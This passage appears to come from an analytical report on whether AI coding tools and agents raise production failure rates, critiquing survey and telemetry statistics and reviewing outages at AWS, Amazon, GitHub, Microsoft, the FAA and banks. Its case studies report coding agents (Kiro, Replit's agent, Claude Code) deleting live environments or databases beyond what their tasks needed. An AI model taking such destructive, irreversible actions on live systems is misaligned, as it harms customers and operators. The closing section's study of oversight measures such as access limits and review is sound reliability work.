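The same respondents associated AI with better code quality. DORA suggests that releases are still less stable because more code, arriving faster, overwhelms deployment pipelines and manual review. But respondents may have judged quality by how the code reads, in which case their answers would fit New Relic's view that AI code looks good at review and runs badly in production.

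A survey association like this one is weak evidence that AI use causes failures. The same person reports both the AI use and the failures, usually from memory, so someone who distrusts AI may overestimate both. Fast growth may lead companies both to use more AI and to have more failures. Teams with unstable software may also turn to AI for help, which would reverse cause and effect. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that 95% of respondents had adopted AI, so the comparison is mainly between heavier and lighter users.

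DORA expects the instability to pass as teams follow a "J-curve", in which performance dips while people learn the new tools, then rises above its old level. That may be right, but the surveys can't confirm it because they don't follow the same teams from year to year. Instability also appeared in both surveys, and many teams should have been past the dip by the second, although newer tools may have started another one.

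DORA ran the 2025 survey in June and July, before coding agents became common. In July 2026, the latest report listed on DORA's website was still the return-on-investment report, which bases its account of instability on the 2025 survey.

#### The rise from 5% to 6%

DORA's return-on-investment report includes a sample calculation in which a company's change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after it adopts AI. DORA chose the numbers for illustration and asks readers to replace them with their own. InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) correctly calls the new rate "assumed", but some readers have taken the increase as a finding.

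The calculation is still useful because it counts both the number of changes and the chance that each one fails. The imaginary company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56, and each failure costs four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour:

- before: 50 × 5% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000
- after: 56 × 6% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

In DORA's sample calculation, failures rise by 34%, from 2.5 a year to 3.36. The extra failures cost $344,000, which is small compared with the $11 million that the company supposedly gains in developers' time, so the return on investment is still 39%. DORA applies the higher failure rate to the whole first year, although it expects the productivity dip to last only three months.

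### Faros's telemetry

Telemetry is data that systems record automatically as people work, so it does not depend on memory. Faros collects it from its customers' code repositories, task trackers, deployment systems and incident records. Its 2026 report covers two years of data, up to March 2026, from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, bugs per developer were 54% higher, bugs per PR 28.7% higher, monthly incidents 57.9% higher and incidents per PR 242.7% higher.

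Comparing each team with itself is better than comparing different teams, because it removes the influence of lasting differences between teams, such as the age of their software. But AI use was rising almost everywhere, so the quarters with the lowest use usually came first. This is therefore essentially a before-and-after comparison, without a comparison group of teams that held back from AI. If a company gained customers during those two years, or told its engineers to start recording minor incidents, the resulting increase in recorded failures would look like an effect of AI.

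The sample may also be smaller than it looks. Faros required data from only six companies before reporting a measure, and the report doesn't give the number of companies behind each incident figure. Teams at the same company share incident rules and often infrastructure, so 1,000 teams at six companies provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent teams would. Faros also left out any measure without a statistically significant link to AI use. That rule favours overestimates, because an effect that looks large by chance is more likely to reach significance.

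Agents opened fewer than 1% of the PRs in this data, compared with more than 40% on GitHub in September 2026. The report therefore describes people who use AI tools heavily but submit the work themselves, and it provides little evidence about agents that carry out whole tasks.

Faros found that strong engineering practices did not protect teams, but this is more compatible with DORA's view than Faros suggests. If a strong team goes from 2 incidents a month to 3 and a weak team goes from 20 to 30, both have 50% more incidents, but the strong team still has a tenth as many. Good practices would therefore limit how many incidents users experience, even though they may not prevent the percentage increase.

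The two also differ on throughput. DORA's respondents reported delivering more, while deployments fell by about 11% in the tenth of Faros's data that recorded them. If those teams' PRs rose by 16.2%, like everyone else's, the average deployment contained about 30% more PRs. Larger deployments are more likely to fail, so this could account for some of the extra incidents.

### Incident figures that do not fit together

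PRs per developer rose by 16.2% in the Faros report. If incidents per PR also rose by 242.7%, then incidents per developer should have risen to about four times their old level:

3.427 × 1.162 ≈ 3.98

Monthly incidents, however, rose to only 1.58 times their old level. For the same teams, this is consistent with the rise in incidents per PR only if the number of developers fell by about 60%, which is very unlikely. The bug figures are consistent with each other. Bugs per PR rose to 1.287 times their old level and PRs per developer to 1.162 times, which together imply that bugs per developer rose to about 1.50 times their old level, close to the reported 1.54. So the problem seems to be specific to incidents per PR.

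One explanation is that the two incident figures come from different companies. Another is the way averages behave when a few teams have very few PRs. Faros explains how it calculated each team's change but not how it combined the teams. Here are two invented teams, with monthly figures:

| | PRs before | Incidents before | PRs after | Incidents after | Change in incidents per PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
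| Team A | 100 | 4 | 208 | 6 | −28% |
| Team B | 100 | 4 | 24 | 6 | +525% |
| Average of the two changes | | | | | +249% |
| Both teams together | 200 | 8 | 232 | 12 | +29% |

Team B might have moved most of its new work to another team while staying responsible for an old service. Together, the teams merge 16% more PRs and have 50% more incidents, which is close to what Faros reported. Incidents per PR rose by only 29% overall, but the average change across teams is 249%, close to the 242.7% Faros reported. Faros may have done something different, but the example shows that all of its figures could be calculated correctly and the 242.7% could still be a very poor guide to a typical change.

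The other two figures give a more plausible estimate. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, PRs per developer by 16.2%, and the number of developers stayed the same, then incidents per PR rose by about 36%.

The report wrongly describes the 242.7% as an increase in the probability that a merged PR causes an incident. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* page correctly calls the measure "a ratio, not a probability", because one PR can be linked to several incidents and the ratio also counts incidents unrelated to the latest merge, such as those caused by a power cut.

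PRs also became 51.3% larger on average. Bugs per PR rose by less, so bugs per changed line fell by roughly 15%. Larger PRs could explain the whole increase in bugs per PR, and much of CodeRabbit's ratio of 1.7. Faros says it plans to examine this in a later edition.

#### Figures wrongly credited to DORA

Some writers attribute the Faros figures to DORA. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), for example, presents the 242% rise in incidents per PR and the rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents as findings of DORA's return-on-investment report, but that report contains neither figure. The article also includes DORA's assumed rise from 5% to 6%, presenting Faros's measurements and DORA's illustration as a single set of results.

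The mistake makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because DORA is better known and has less commercial interest in the result. It could also mislead a manager who is deciding whether AI is worth the money. DORA's sample calculation assumes that failures per deployment rise by 20%, and it gives a first-year return of 39%. If they rose by 242.7% instead, the return would drop to about 9%.

### Different results from the same company

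Faros has published results from three sets of data. The first, released in July 2025, came from about 10,000 developers. The newest results appear in Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) and cover the latest 12 months.

| Change with higher AI use | July 2025 | March 2026 | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRs merged per developer | +98% | +16.2% | — |
| Average PR size | +154% | +51.3% | +71.8% |
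| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% | — |
| Bugs per PR | — | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Incidents per PR | — | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | — | +57.9% | +125.4% |

In the 2025 data, PRs per developer nearly doubled and bugs per developer barely rose, which implies that bugs per PR fell by about 45%. In the next report, bugs per PR rose. Faros warns that the first two reports cover different groups of companies and should not be read as a precise trend. The warning is fair, and the change from a fall to a rise also suggests that the results depend heavily on which companies are sampled.

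The newest incident figures are consistent with each other. Monthly incidents rose to 2.25 times their old level and incidents per PR to 1.145 times, which would happen if the number of PRs roughly doubled. On these numbers, PR volume accounts for about four fifths of the increase in incidents, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. This supports the view of Osmani and others that volume is the main problem.

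Faros takes the much smaller rise in incidents per PR as a sign that quality per change has stabilised. That may be right, but if the starting point also falls within the latest 12 months, most teams were already using AI heavily by then, and the 14.5% rise would come on top of any earlier increase. Nothing in the data suggests that teams have returned to the failure rate they had before AI.

Teams also took 25.8% longer to fix problems. If that increase applies to incidents, total time spent in incidents rose to about 2.8 times its old level. AI may help engineers find the cause of an outage, but these companies have not become faster at repair overall.

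Cortex, which sells a system for tracking a company's services, found that incidents per pull request rose 23.5%. That is between Faros's newest figure of 14.5% and the 36% implied by Faros's March data. An increase of that size is a reasonable working estimate, but a weak one because both companies sell tools for managing the problem and neither compared teams that adopted AI with similar teams that had not.

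### Companies' own figures

Companies' own accounts of using AI usually include the growth in their output but not their incident rates. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, the company reviewed its reliability controls and changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back bad releases. With more than twice as many changes, Spotify would have had more incidents than before unless it cut the failure rate per change by more than half. The extra rollback capacity suggests that its engineers did not want to rely on a reduction that large.

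The best evidence against a rise in production failures is the flat revert rate at the company that He and colleagues studied, but they had no incident records to check it against. DX's mixed results suggest that an average would hide a lot of variation between companies.

Many cloud services have public status pages that list incidents and sometimes explain them. Outsiders can count the incidents, but the pages rarely give the number of changes the company made, and each company decides which problems are serious enough to list. A rise in the count could mean less reliable software, more software or more honest reporting.

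### Records that would settle the question

A large company probably has most of the necessary data already. It would need to publish, for each team and month:

- the number of PRs, changed lines and deployments, starting at least a year before the team adopted AI
- every incident that affected users, with its length and the number of customers affected, under a definition that stays the same throughout
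- the change that set off each incident, if there was one, with the date of the change and whether AI wrote it
- how much the team used AI, and how many users its service had.

The first two items would show whether users had more trouble and how much of it came from volume. The third would let researchers exclude power cuts and other incidents that no change caused. It would also reveal latent defects, such as a change in July that might cause an incident in November. The last would let researchers compare teams that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later, and account for growth in the services themselves.

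The company would not need an enormous number of incidents. For two periods of equal length, a version of the earlier sample-size formula gives the number of incidents required in the first period, where *k* is the factor by which incidents rise:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + *k*) / (*k* − 1)²

A company would need about 24 incidents in the first period to detect a doubling, about 60 to detect the 58% rise that Faros reported, and about 430 to detect a 20% rise. To compare the change with the change in teams that had not yet adopted AI, it would need roughly twice as many incidents in each group. A large cloud company could reach the lower numbers alone, but several companies would probably have to pool their records to detect a 20% rise.

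Most companies can no longer introduce AI assistants to teams in random order, because few teams are left that do not use them. In Faros's data, 80% of teams already used AI regularly. But a company that plans to let agents open PRs or deploy changes on their own could still give teams that permission in random order over six months, then compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Because chance would decide which teams went first, company growth, new managers and changes in incident reporting would affect both groups equally.

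## What caused the large outages of 2025 and 2026

The companies and agencies behind the best-known outages of 2025 and 2026 have blamed faulty automation, bad settings, overload, a dormant defect and a router. None of them has blamed AI-written code. AI was involved in other ways. One agent reportedly deleted a live system, traffic from agents strained GitHub, and some banks are said to have broken their own services while patching flaws that AI had found. Companies rarely disclose who or what wrote the code that failed, so AI-written code may have contributed more than anyone has reported.

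### Are outages becoming more frequent?

Nobody has a count of outages good enough to show whether they have become more common since developers began using coding agents. The largest public count comes from IncidentHub, a company that monitors providers' status pages. Barua (2026), in *H1 2026 Cloud and SaaS Reliability Report*, counted 30,246 outages at 1,082 providers between January and June. May had the most, 6,070, about 20% above the monthly average. Six months is too short to separate a trend from ordinary variation, and many developers already used coding agents by January, so the count doesn't cover an earlier period for comparison.

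Barua counted only providers that IncidentHub had monitored for the whole six months. This avoided a common distortion, in which a tracker records more outages only because it monitors more services. For example, a tracker that follows 500 services, each with four outages a year, would record 2,000 outages one year and 4,000 the next if it added 500 similar services.

Differences in reporting are harder to remove. In the same six months, IncidentHub recorded 487 outages at Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, 14 at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and 2 at Google Cloud. Cloudflare has hundreds of locations and may post a notice when one of them has trouble, while other companies announce only widespread failures. Barua therefore warns against using the counts to rank providers. Reporting also affects trends. Outages shorter than an hour became more common during the six months, while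 the number lasting between one and 24 hours hardly changed. Companies may have had more minor faults or reported more of them.

Two trackers can also reach opposite conclusions. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 215 services from October 2025 to February 2026 and describes payments as the quietest category. In IncidentHub's data, payment companies averaged 67 outages each, while cloud providers averaged 55. The two trackers cover different periods and companies, and they probably also use different rules for what to count.

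Estimates for GitHub vary even more. IncidentHub's 169 outages come to 28 a month, whereas Nordic APIs gives four or five a month for early 2026. A third-party tracker put GitHub's uptime at 85.51% over 90 days, according to Gergely, in *The Pulse*. That seems to mean that GitHub was down for a seventh of the time, but the tracker counted every period in which any part of GitHub was down. If a platform has ten parts that fail independently, and each works 98.5% of the time, then:

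share of time with every part working = 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 86%

A programmer who needs only two of the ten parts would have both available 97% of the time.

Network monitors avoid the problem of self-reporting by sending test traffic to a service and recording whether it responds. Their counts depend on how many services and locations they test, and they miss failures where a service responds but does the wrong thing. On 23 April 2026, for example, a bug in GitHub's merging tool removed earlier changes from customers' code while the site kept working. It affected 2,092 pull requests, and customers had to find and restore the missing code by hand.

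AI companies averaged about 80 outages each in IncidentHub's data, the most of any large category. AI-written code may have contributed, since these companies use AI to write much of their own code, but Nordic APIs attributes their poor record to adding computing capacity, releasing new models and serving fast-growing demand all at once.

### Two failures at Amazon Web Services

On 20 October 2025, a fault in one AWS region disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and many other services. It began in the software that automatically manages network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database. That software had a race condition, meaning that two processes worked on the same data at once and the result depended on which finished first. For example, one process might delete an old list of addresses just after the other had put it into use. In this case, DynamoDB's regional address disappeared,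 so other programs could not find the database even though it still existed.

The failure spread to 141 services. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking tool Jira, ran its products in several regions to protect against such a failure. Jira still worked badly for 22 hours because some of its requests passed through the broken region.

Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, stresses that the published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code. AI could have written that automation, but there is no public evidence that it did. Other large outages of the period began in a similar way. Google Cloud had a three-hour global outage in June 2025 after an automated system sent out a bad update to its quota checks. Cloudflare took down thousands of websites that November when a file in its bot-detection system grew larger than the software could handle. In both cases, a system built to copy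 changes around the world quickly copied a mistake, and it would have done so whether a person or an AI had made it.

Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, reportedly caused the second AWS failure, a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro change a live system and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which the service ran. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this and another recent outage were "small but entirely foreseeable".

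Amazon called the cause "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro normally asks permission before acting, but that the engineer involved had broader access than expected. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also denied that a second outage had happened. It did not say in its published statement whether Kiro had deleted anything.

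Both sides could be largely right about the December event. Amazon is correct that a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have deleted the environment. That explains why nothing stopped the deletion, but not why the agent attempted it. An engineer who wanted a small change would seldom choose to delete everything and start again, so the choice of tool may have made the mistake more likely.

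Agents have made similar mistakes elsewhere. In 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from a customer's application database, which Replit had not properly separated from the development database. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost his website's live system, including years of course data, while updating the site with Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real. Replit and Grigorev both recovered the data. In all three cases, an agent's action on a live system caused the harm, so measuring the quality of AI-written code would not have predicted it.

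### The crashes at Amazon's shop

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week of early March 2026. During the longest, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon has come closer than any other large company to linking its own outages to AI-assisted changes. AWS was not involved, however, so these were not failures of shared cloud services.

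An internal document for a meeting about the incidents gave "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a pattern that went back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

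Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It said that in that incident an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also described the meeting as a routine weekly review.

The document and Amazon's reply do not necessarily conflict. If an engineer takes an agent's advice but writes every line by hand, the change is AI-assisted but the code is not AI-written. The document also covered several months, while the reply seems to concern only the recent incidents. The deletion is hard to interpret because an editor could have removed the line either because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

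Amazon's own descriptions of the AI-related incident differ as well. Nolan reports that the company also said the incident's cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread too far. The agent misread an old page, the engineer trusted the agent, and the system let one error affect the whole site. Both descriptions could be accurate, depending on which of these three steps one calls the cause.

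### GitHub and the traffic from agents

Fedorov, GitHub's technology chief, blamed traffic from agents for much of the platform's trouble in 2026. Gergely doubts that this is a sufficient excuse. Fedorov's chart of rising load had no scale, but figures Gergely obtained from GitHub showed that load had grown about 3.5 times in two years, which many services could handle by adding servers. GitHub began its plan for ten times the capacity only in October 2025, although Google was already preparing for ten times as much code that summer. GitHub was also moving from its own data centres to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Gergely adds that GitHub's direct competitors, GitLab and Bitbucket, presumably face similar growth but fail less often.

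The comparison with competitors is weak. IncidentHub recorded 72 outages at GitLab and 10 at Bitbucket, but Barua points out that these numbers aren't adjusted for each company's traffic or number of projects. The point about planning is stronger, because GitHub's owner, Microsoft, sells AI coding tools and had good reason to expect the growth.

A 3.5-fold rise can still do great damage to a system that is already nearly full. In the simplest model of a queue, with requests arriving at random:

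average time per request = time to process one request ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

When a system runs at 80% of capacity, a request takes 5 times as long as it would on an idle system. At 98%, it takes 50 times as long, and a small burst of traffic is enough to make the queue grow without limit. In August, GitHub found one of its caches (fast temporary storage) running at 98% at peak times and moved work elsewhere to bring it down to 80%.

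GitHub's monthly reports can be used to check how often overload was the cause. February was GitHub's worst month of the half-year by IncidentHub's count, and GitHub (2026) attributes none of the six incidents it lists for that month to growth. Two came from a change to how GitHub stored user settings, two from other faulty changes, and one from a failover (a switch to backup equipment) that connected to a read-only database. The sixth and longest happened because a security policy, applied by mistake at GitHub's computing provider, blocked access to data that virtual machines need to start.

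In August, by contrast, three of the five incidents that GitHub (2026) describes happened because systems had too little spare capacity. These three lasted about 21 hours, out of 33 for all five. On 6 August, a routine deployment briefly took some capacity out of service, and the remaining systems could not carry the load. GitHub rolled the deployment back and confirmed that the deployed code was not at fault. On 17 August, a new peak in traffic overloaded a data centre, and a latent defect made client programs repeat their failed requests, which multiplied the traffic. The imaginary storage service with the two-second wait would collapse in almost exactly the same way. On 26 August, a burst of events overwhelmed a database, and GitHub acknowledged that its shared infrastructure had not kept up with growth. The other two incidents began at outside suppliers.

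The evidence therefore supports Fedorov's explanation well for August but only weakly for February. GitHub did not say how much of the August traffic came from agents, but agents opened a large and growing share of its pull requests in those months, so they probably contributed a lot. Some of GitHub's other failures were unrelated to load. At the end of April, a repair job meant for one project ran without its safety settings and removed about 1.8 billion records from the search index, which left pull requests missing from search results for more than two days.

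### Microsoft 365 and the dormant defect

The best-documented large outage happened on 12 November 2026. Most people who used Outlook with Microsoft's business email service lost access to their mailboxes, and parts of Teams, Copilot and other products also failed.

In July, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that direct traffic to these services, and the update contained a defect that caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a piece of shared data while the others wait. A processor with more cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them compete for the same lock, and the waiting itself can use up the machine's processing capacity. Microsoft's load tests missed the problem because they focused on older machines with fewer cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

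The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity went out of service, traffic from Teams moved onto the same gateway that carried email, and North American usage reached its daily peak. The lost capacity alone would have raised the load on each remaining server by about 16%. When one server froze, its traffic moved to healthy servers elsewhere in the world, which then froze for the same reason. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, so each working server would have faced at least five times its normal share of the traffic.

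Recovery was slow because the defect was old. A company can usually undo a recent change within minutes, but Microsoft had to find the July change and then write an update to reverse it. Engineers had to restart the frozen servers, install the update and restart them again, while waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back online.

In its incident report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) states, "This change was not caused by AI tooling." Its president, Brad Smith, also said on television that the outage was not linked to AI, according to IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026). The formal report to customers deserves more weight than the interview remark, but its wording leaves open whether AI played any part. An engineer may have written the update without any AI, but may also have accepted a few lines from Copilot or used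 AI to design the load tests that missed the defect.

Microsoft's account also changed in a smaller way. In its first report, it attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but in the later one it referred to planned maintenance. Smith also mentioned a "newer update". All three descriptions may refer to the same event, but the differences are a reason not to treat a first explanation as final.

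The case did not involve AI, but it is still relevant to AI-written code. The update passed its tests, ran for months and failed only when several ordinary conditions coincided. A study that followed it for 90 days, as Kraishan's followed pull requests, might well have recorded it as a success. Nadella said that Microsoft should have had "bulkheads", barriers that keep a failure in one part of a system from reaching the others. Such barriers would limit the damage from mistakes in code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

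### The router that stopped US flights

On 13 November, the day after Microsoft's outage, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Officials traced the problem to a router, a device that passes data between networks, although many people had suspected a connection with AI or a cyberattack.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first blamed the ground stop on a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). By 17 November, the FAA had said that a newly installed router at a remote site overwhelmed its network, and it had halted further installations (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*). A later explanation was that two models of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre cables had made the problem worse (AiSeek,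 2026, *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights*). Communications and radar became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports.

None of these accounts involves AI. The first account could have suggested a broken device, but the last suggests a mismatch between the two models that testing them together might have revealed. Someone who classified the outage on its first day would have recorded the wrong kind of cause.

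### Did hurried patching cause the other November outages?

During the same few days, customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had trouble with their accounts, Apple Pay and iCloud failed, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified information. United Airlines also had a long system outage that month. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that he believed "the SI", or superintelligence, was responsible, according to *The Trump White House is starting to admit* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He gave reporters a more ordinary explanation, that new technology had overwhelmed very old computer systems (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

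Nadella attributed the outages to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. He said that three critical patches had arrived that day for open-source packages alone. Patching has certainly increased. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

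The growth in the number of fixes could by itself cause many more failures. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important at a particular bank, a monthly update with 170 fixes would break something 1.7% of the time, and one with 1,400 fixes would do so 13% of the time. If hurried testing doubled the risk per fix, the larger update would break something 24% of the time. These risks are invented, and no bank uses every product that Microsoft patches, but the example shows that even careful patching can cause more outages when the number of fixes grows enough.

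The evidence that patching caused particular outages is much weaker. Three anonymous sources told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that hurried patches were to blame. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the bank and NSA outages. But Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the Washington Sun's central claim misleading, because the official explanations from JPMorgan, the NSA and the FAA contradicted it.

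A few days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed recent banking problems on security patching in response to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). His account is better evidence than an anonymous source's, because he is named and was admitting that his industry's own repairs had caused the problems. But the explanation flatters banks, since it presents the failures as a side effect of protecting customers. It is also not a technical report that outside engineers could check.

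Hurried patching is therefore a credible cause of some of the bank outages, though nobody has proven that it caused any of them. It does not explain the FAA's ground stop, and Nadella said that it had no direct link to Microsoft's outage. Even if patching did break the banks' systems, the AI involved had found flaws in old software, and nobody has shown that it also wrote the faulty patches.

People who accept the explanation disagree about how long the problem will last. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying flaws. He compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. Constantin quotes Nadella, who compared the problem to the Y2K bug but would not predict an end because the models keep improving.

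### How the cases compare

| Outage | Stated cause | AI's part | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Race condition in address management | None reported | Good on the mechanism; authorship unknown |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Engineer's access was too broad | An agent reportedly deleted the environment | Anonymous sources against a company statement |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | User error that spread too far | Bad advice in one incident; perhaps more | Leaked document against a company statement |
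| GitHub, February 2026 | Faulty changes and failover | None reported | GitHub's own reports; authorship unknown |
| GitHub, August 2026 | Mostly too little capacity | Agents probably added much of the load | Good on overload; agents' share not given |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Latent defect from July | Microsoft denies any | Good on the mechanism; denial unchecked |
| FAA, November 2026 | Incompatible routers | None reported | Official account, revised twice |
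| US banks, November 2026 | Disputed; perhaps hurried patches | Found the flaws that needed patching | One named executive; otherwise second-hand |

In three of the eight rows, the companies or their critics say AI affected the system through an action, a piece of advice or extra traffic rather than through code. A fourth row, on the banks, may involve patches for flaws that AI found. If these cases are at all typical, counting defects in AI-written code will miss much of AI's effect on reliability.

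### Why famous outages cannot give a rate

The table probably overrepresents AI-related cases among small outages, because an AI connection attracts news coverage. Large outages become widely known whatever their cause. The Cost Explorer interruption affected one minor service in one region, and Amazon says no customer asked about it, but it became international news because an AI agent was involved. Most of the more than 30,000 outages that IncidentHub recorded in the first half of 2026 got no such attention.

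Even a fair sample of outages would not be enough, because nobody knows how many changes AI wrote without causing one. If AI-written changes caused a share *s* of the outages and made up a share *a* of all changes, then:

risk of an AI-written change ÷ risk of a human change = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*a* / (1 − *a*)]

Whether AI-written changes are more likely than human ones to cause outages depends on what share of all changes AI wrote. Suppose that investigators traced 3 of 10 large outages to AI-written changes and the other 7 to human ones. If AI wrote 17% of all changes, which was AI agents' share of new pull requests on GitHub in March 2026, then an AI-written change would be about twice as likely as a human one to cause a large outage. If AI wrote 40%, the agents' share in September, it would be about a third less likely.

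Latent defects make it harder to choose which period's share of AI-written changes to use. Microsoft's November outage came from a faulty change made in July, so a researcher would have to use the share for July. Ten outages are also too few for a precise estimate. If 3 came from AI-written changes, the true long-run share of outages from such changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

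### Why a denial is hard to check

Outsiders can't see a cloud company's private code or the record of who wrote it, so they have to rely on what the company says. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is neutral, since both sell AI coding tools. An executive who lied would risk being exposed because employees leak documents, as they did at Amazon. But a company can mislead without lying by answering a narrower question than the one people are asking. The statement "None of the incidents involved AI-written code" could be true even if AI advice, AI-written tests or AI review contributed to an incident.

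A company may not know whether AI wrote the code that caused an outage, since AI-written code often carries no mark. Investigators who trace the outage to a line written four months earlier would have to ask its author, who may not remember. The company could honestly report that it found no evidence of AI involvement, even though it had no way of finding any.

Accusations are just as hard to check. The people who described the deletion by Kiro and the banks' private explanations were anonymous, and some may have been repeating what colleagues told them. Employees who dislike pressure to use AI also have a reason to blame it. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, and one Amazon engineer complained to Nolan that some colleagues had stopped reviewing code.

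### What incident reports should disclose

Microsoft's report shows that a company can explain an outage in detail within about a week. It covers the age of the defect, the conditions that set it off and the obstacles to recovery. For outsiders to judge AI's part, reports on serious incidents would also need to include:

- who or what wrote the faulty change, its tests and its review, with separate entries for "AI-written", "AI-assisted", "no AI" and "unknown"
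- how the company found this out, whether from logs, marks in the code or an engineer's memory
- any action that an agent took on the live system, the access it had and whether a person approved the action
- whether the change was a security patch, how urgent it was and how long the company tested it compared with its usual practice
- how close the system was to its capacity, and how much of the traffic came from agents
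- how many changes the company made to the same service in the month of the faulty change, and what share of them AI wrote.

The last item would supply the missing *a* in the formula for relative risk. Companies would have to publish it for every serious incident, including those in which AI had no part, because reporting only AI-related failures would repeat the bias of the news coverage. They should also keep earlier versions of each report available, so that readers can see when a company changes its explanation from a problem the day before to planned maintenance, or removes a reference to AI.

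## Oversight when agents write critical code

Companies and open-source projects use many measures to control agents' work, but researchers have tested few of them. Those tests counted warnings or undetected bugs, not outages, so the argument for every measure in the table depends partly on reasoning about how it works.

| Measure | Failure it mainly addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
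| Senior approval of AI-assisted changes | Mistakes that an experienced engineer would spot | No published test | Senior engineers' time |
| Limits on agents in live systems | Deleted data and servers | Several accidents, no trial | Slower emergency repairs |
| Review matched to possible harm | Too little attention to dangerous changes | Indirect, from tests of AI reviewers | Keeping the risk ratings up to date |
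| Tests and AI review before merging | Faults visible in the code or under test | Tests on known bugs | Computing and waiting time |
| Gradual release and rollback | Faults that appear quickly | Long use, no trial specific to AI | Slower security fixes |
| Written instructions to agents | Needless complexity | One observational study | A few pages of text |
| Comprehension audits | Engineers who don't understand their own system | Related experiments only | Interviews and paused work |

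### Approval by senior engineers

After the crashes at Amazon's online store in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. A senior reviewer might well catch a mistake like the bad advice one Amazon engineer took from an agent. But if Amazon is right that AI tools played a part in only one of the incidents, the rule would have applied to at most that one.

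There are no published results from such a rule, and I see two reasons to doubt that it would work well for long. The first is that senior engineers may not have enough time to review every change properly. If a company's senior engineers can spare 50 hours a month for approvals and the company makes 1,000 changes, each change gets three minutes. A reviewer could notice an edit to the wrong file in that time, but couldn't work out what happens when the disks are slow. Engineers already often approve changes without reading them, and requiring senior approval for every change would probably make this more common.

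The second reason is that the rule depends on engineers admitting they used AI. Engineers who don't disclose it can merge a change immediately instead of waiting for a senior colleague's approval. At a company where AI writes nine in ten changes, the rule also requires senior approval for nearly every change.

### Limits on what agents may do in live systems

An agent with read-only access can diagnose a slow storage service but can't delete it. Companies can give each agent its own account instead of letting it use an engineer's, deny it permission to delete, and keep backups where it can't reach them. They can also require a second person to approve anything irreversible. After its coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted a live environment in December 2025, Amazon said it had made peer review mandatory for access to production. Replit began automatically separating its customers' development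 and production databases after its agent deleted a customer's data.

No one has tested these limits in a trial, but the case for them is strong. In each of the known deletions, an agent had access it did not need for its task, and narrower access would probably have prevented the damage. The limits also protect against careless people and faulty scripts, so a company can adopt them without first settling whether AI was to blame.

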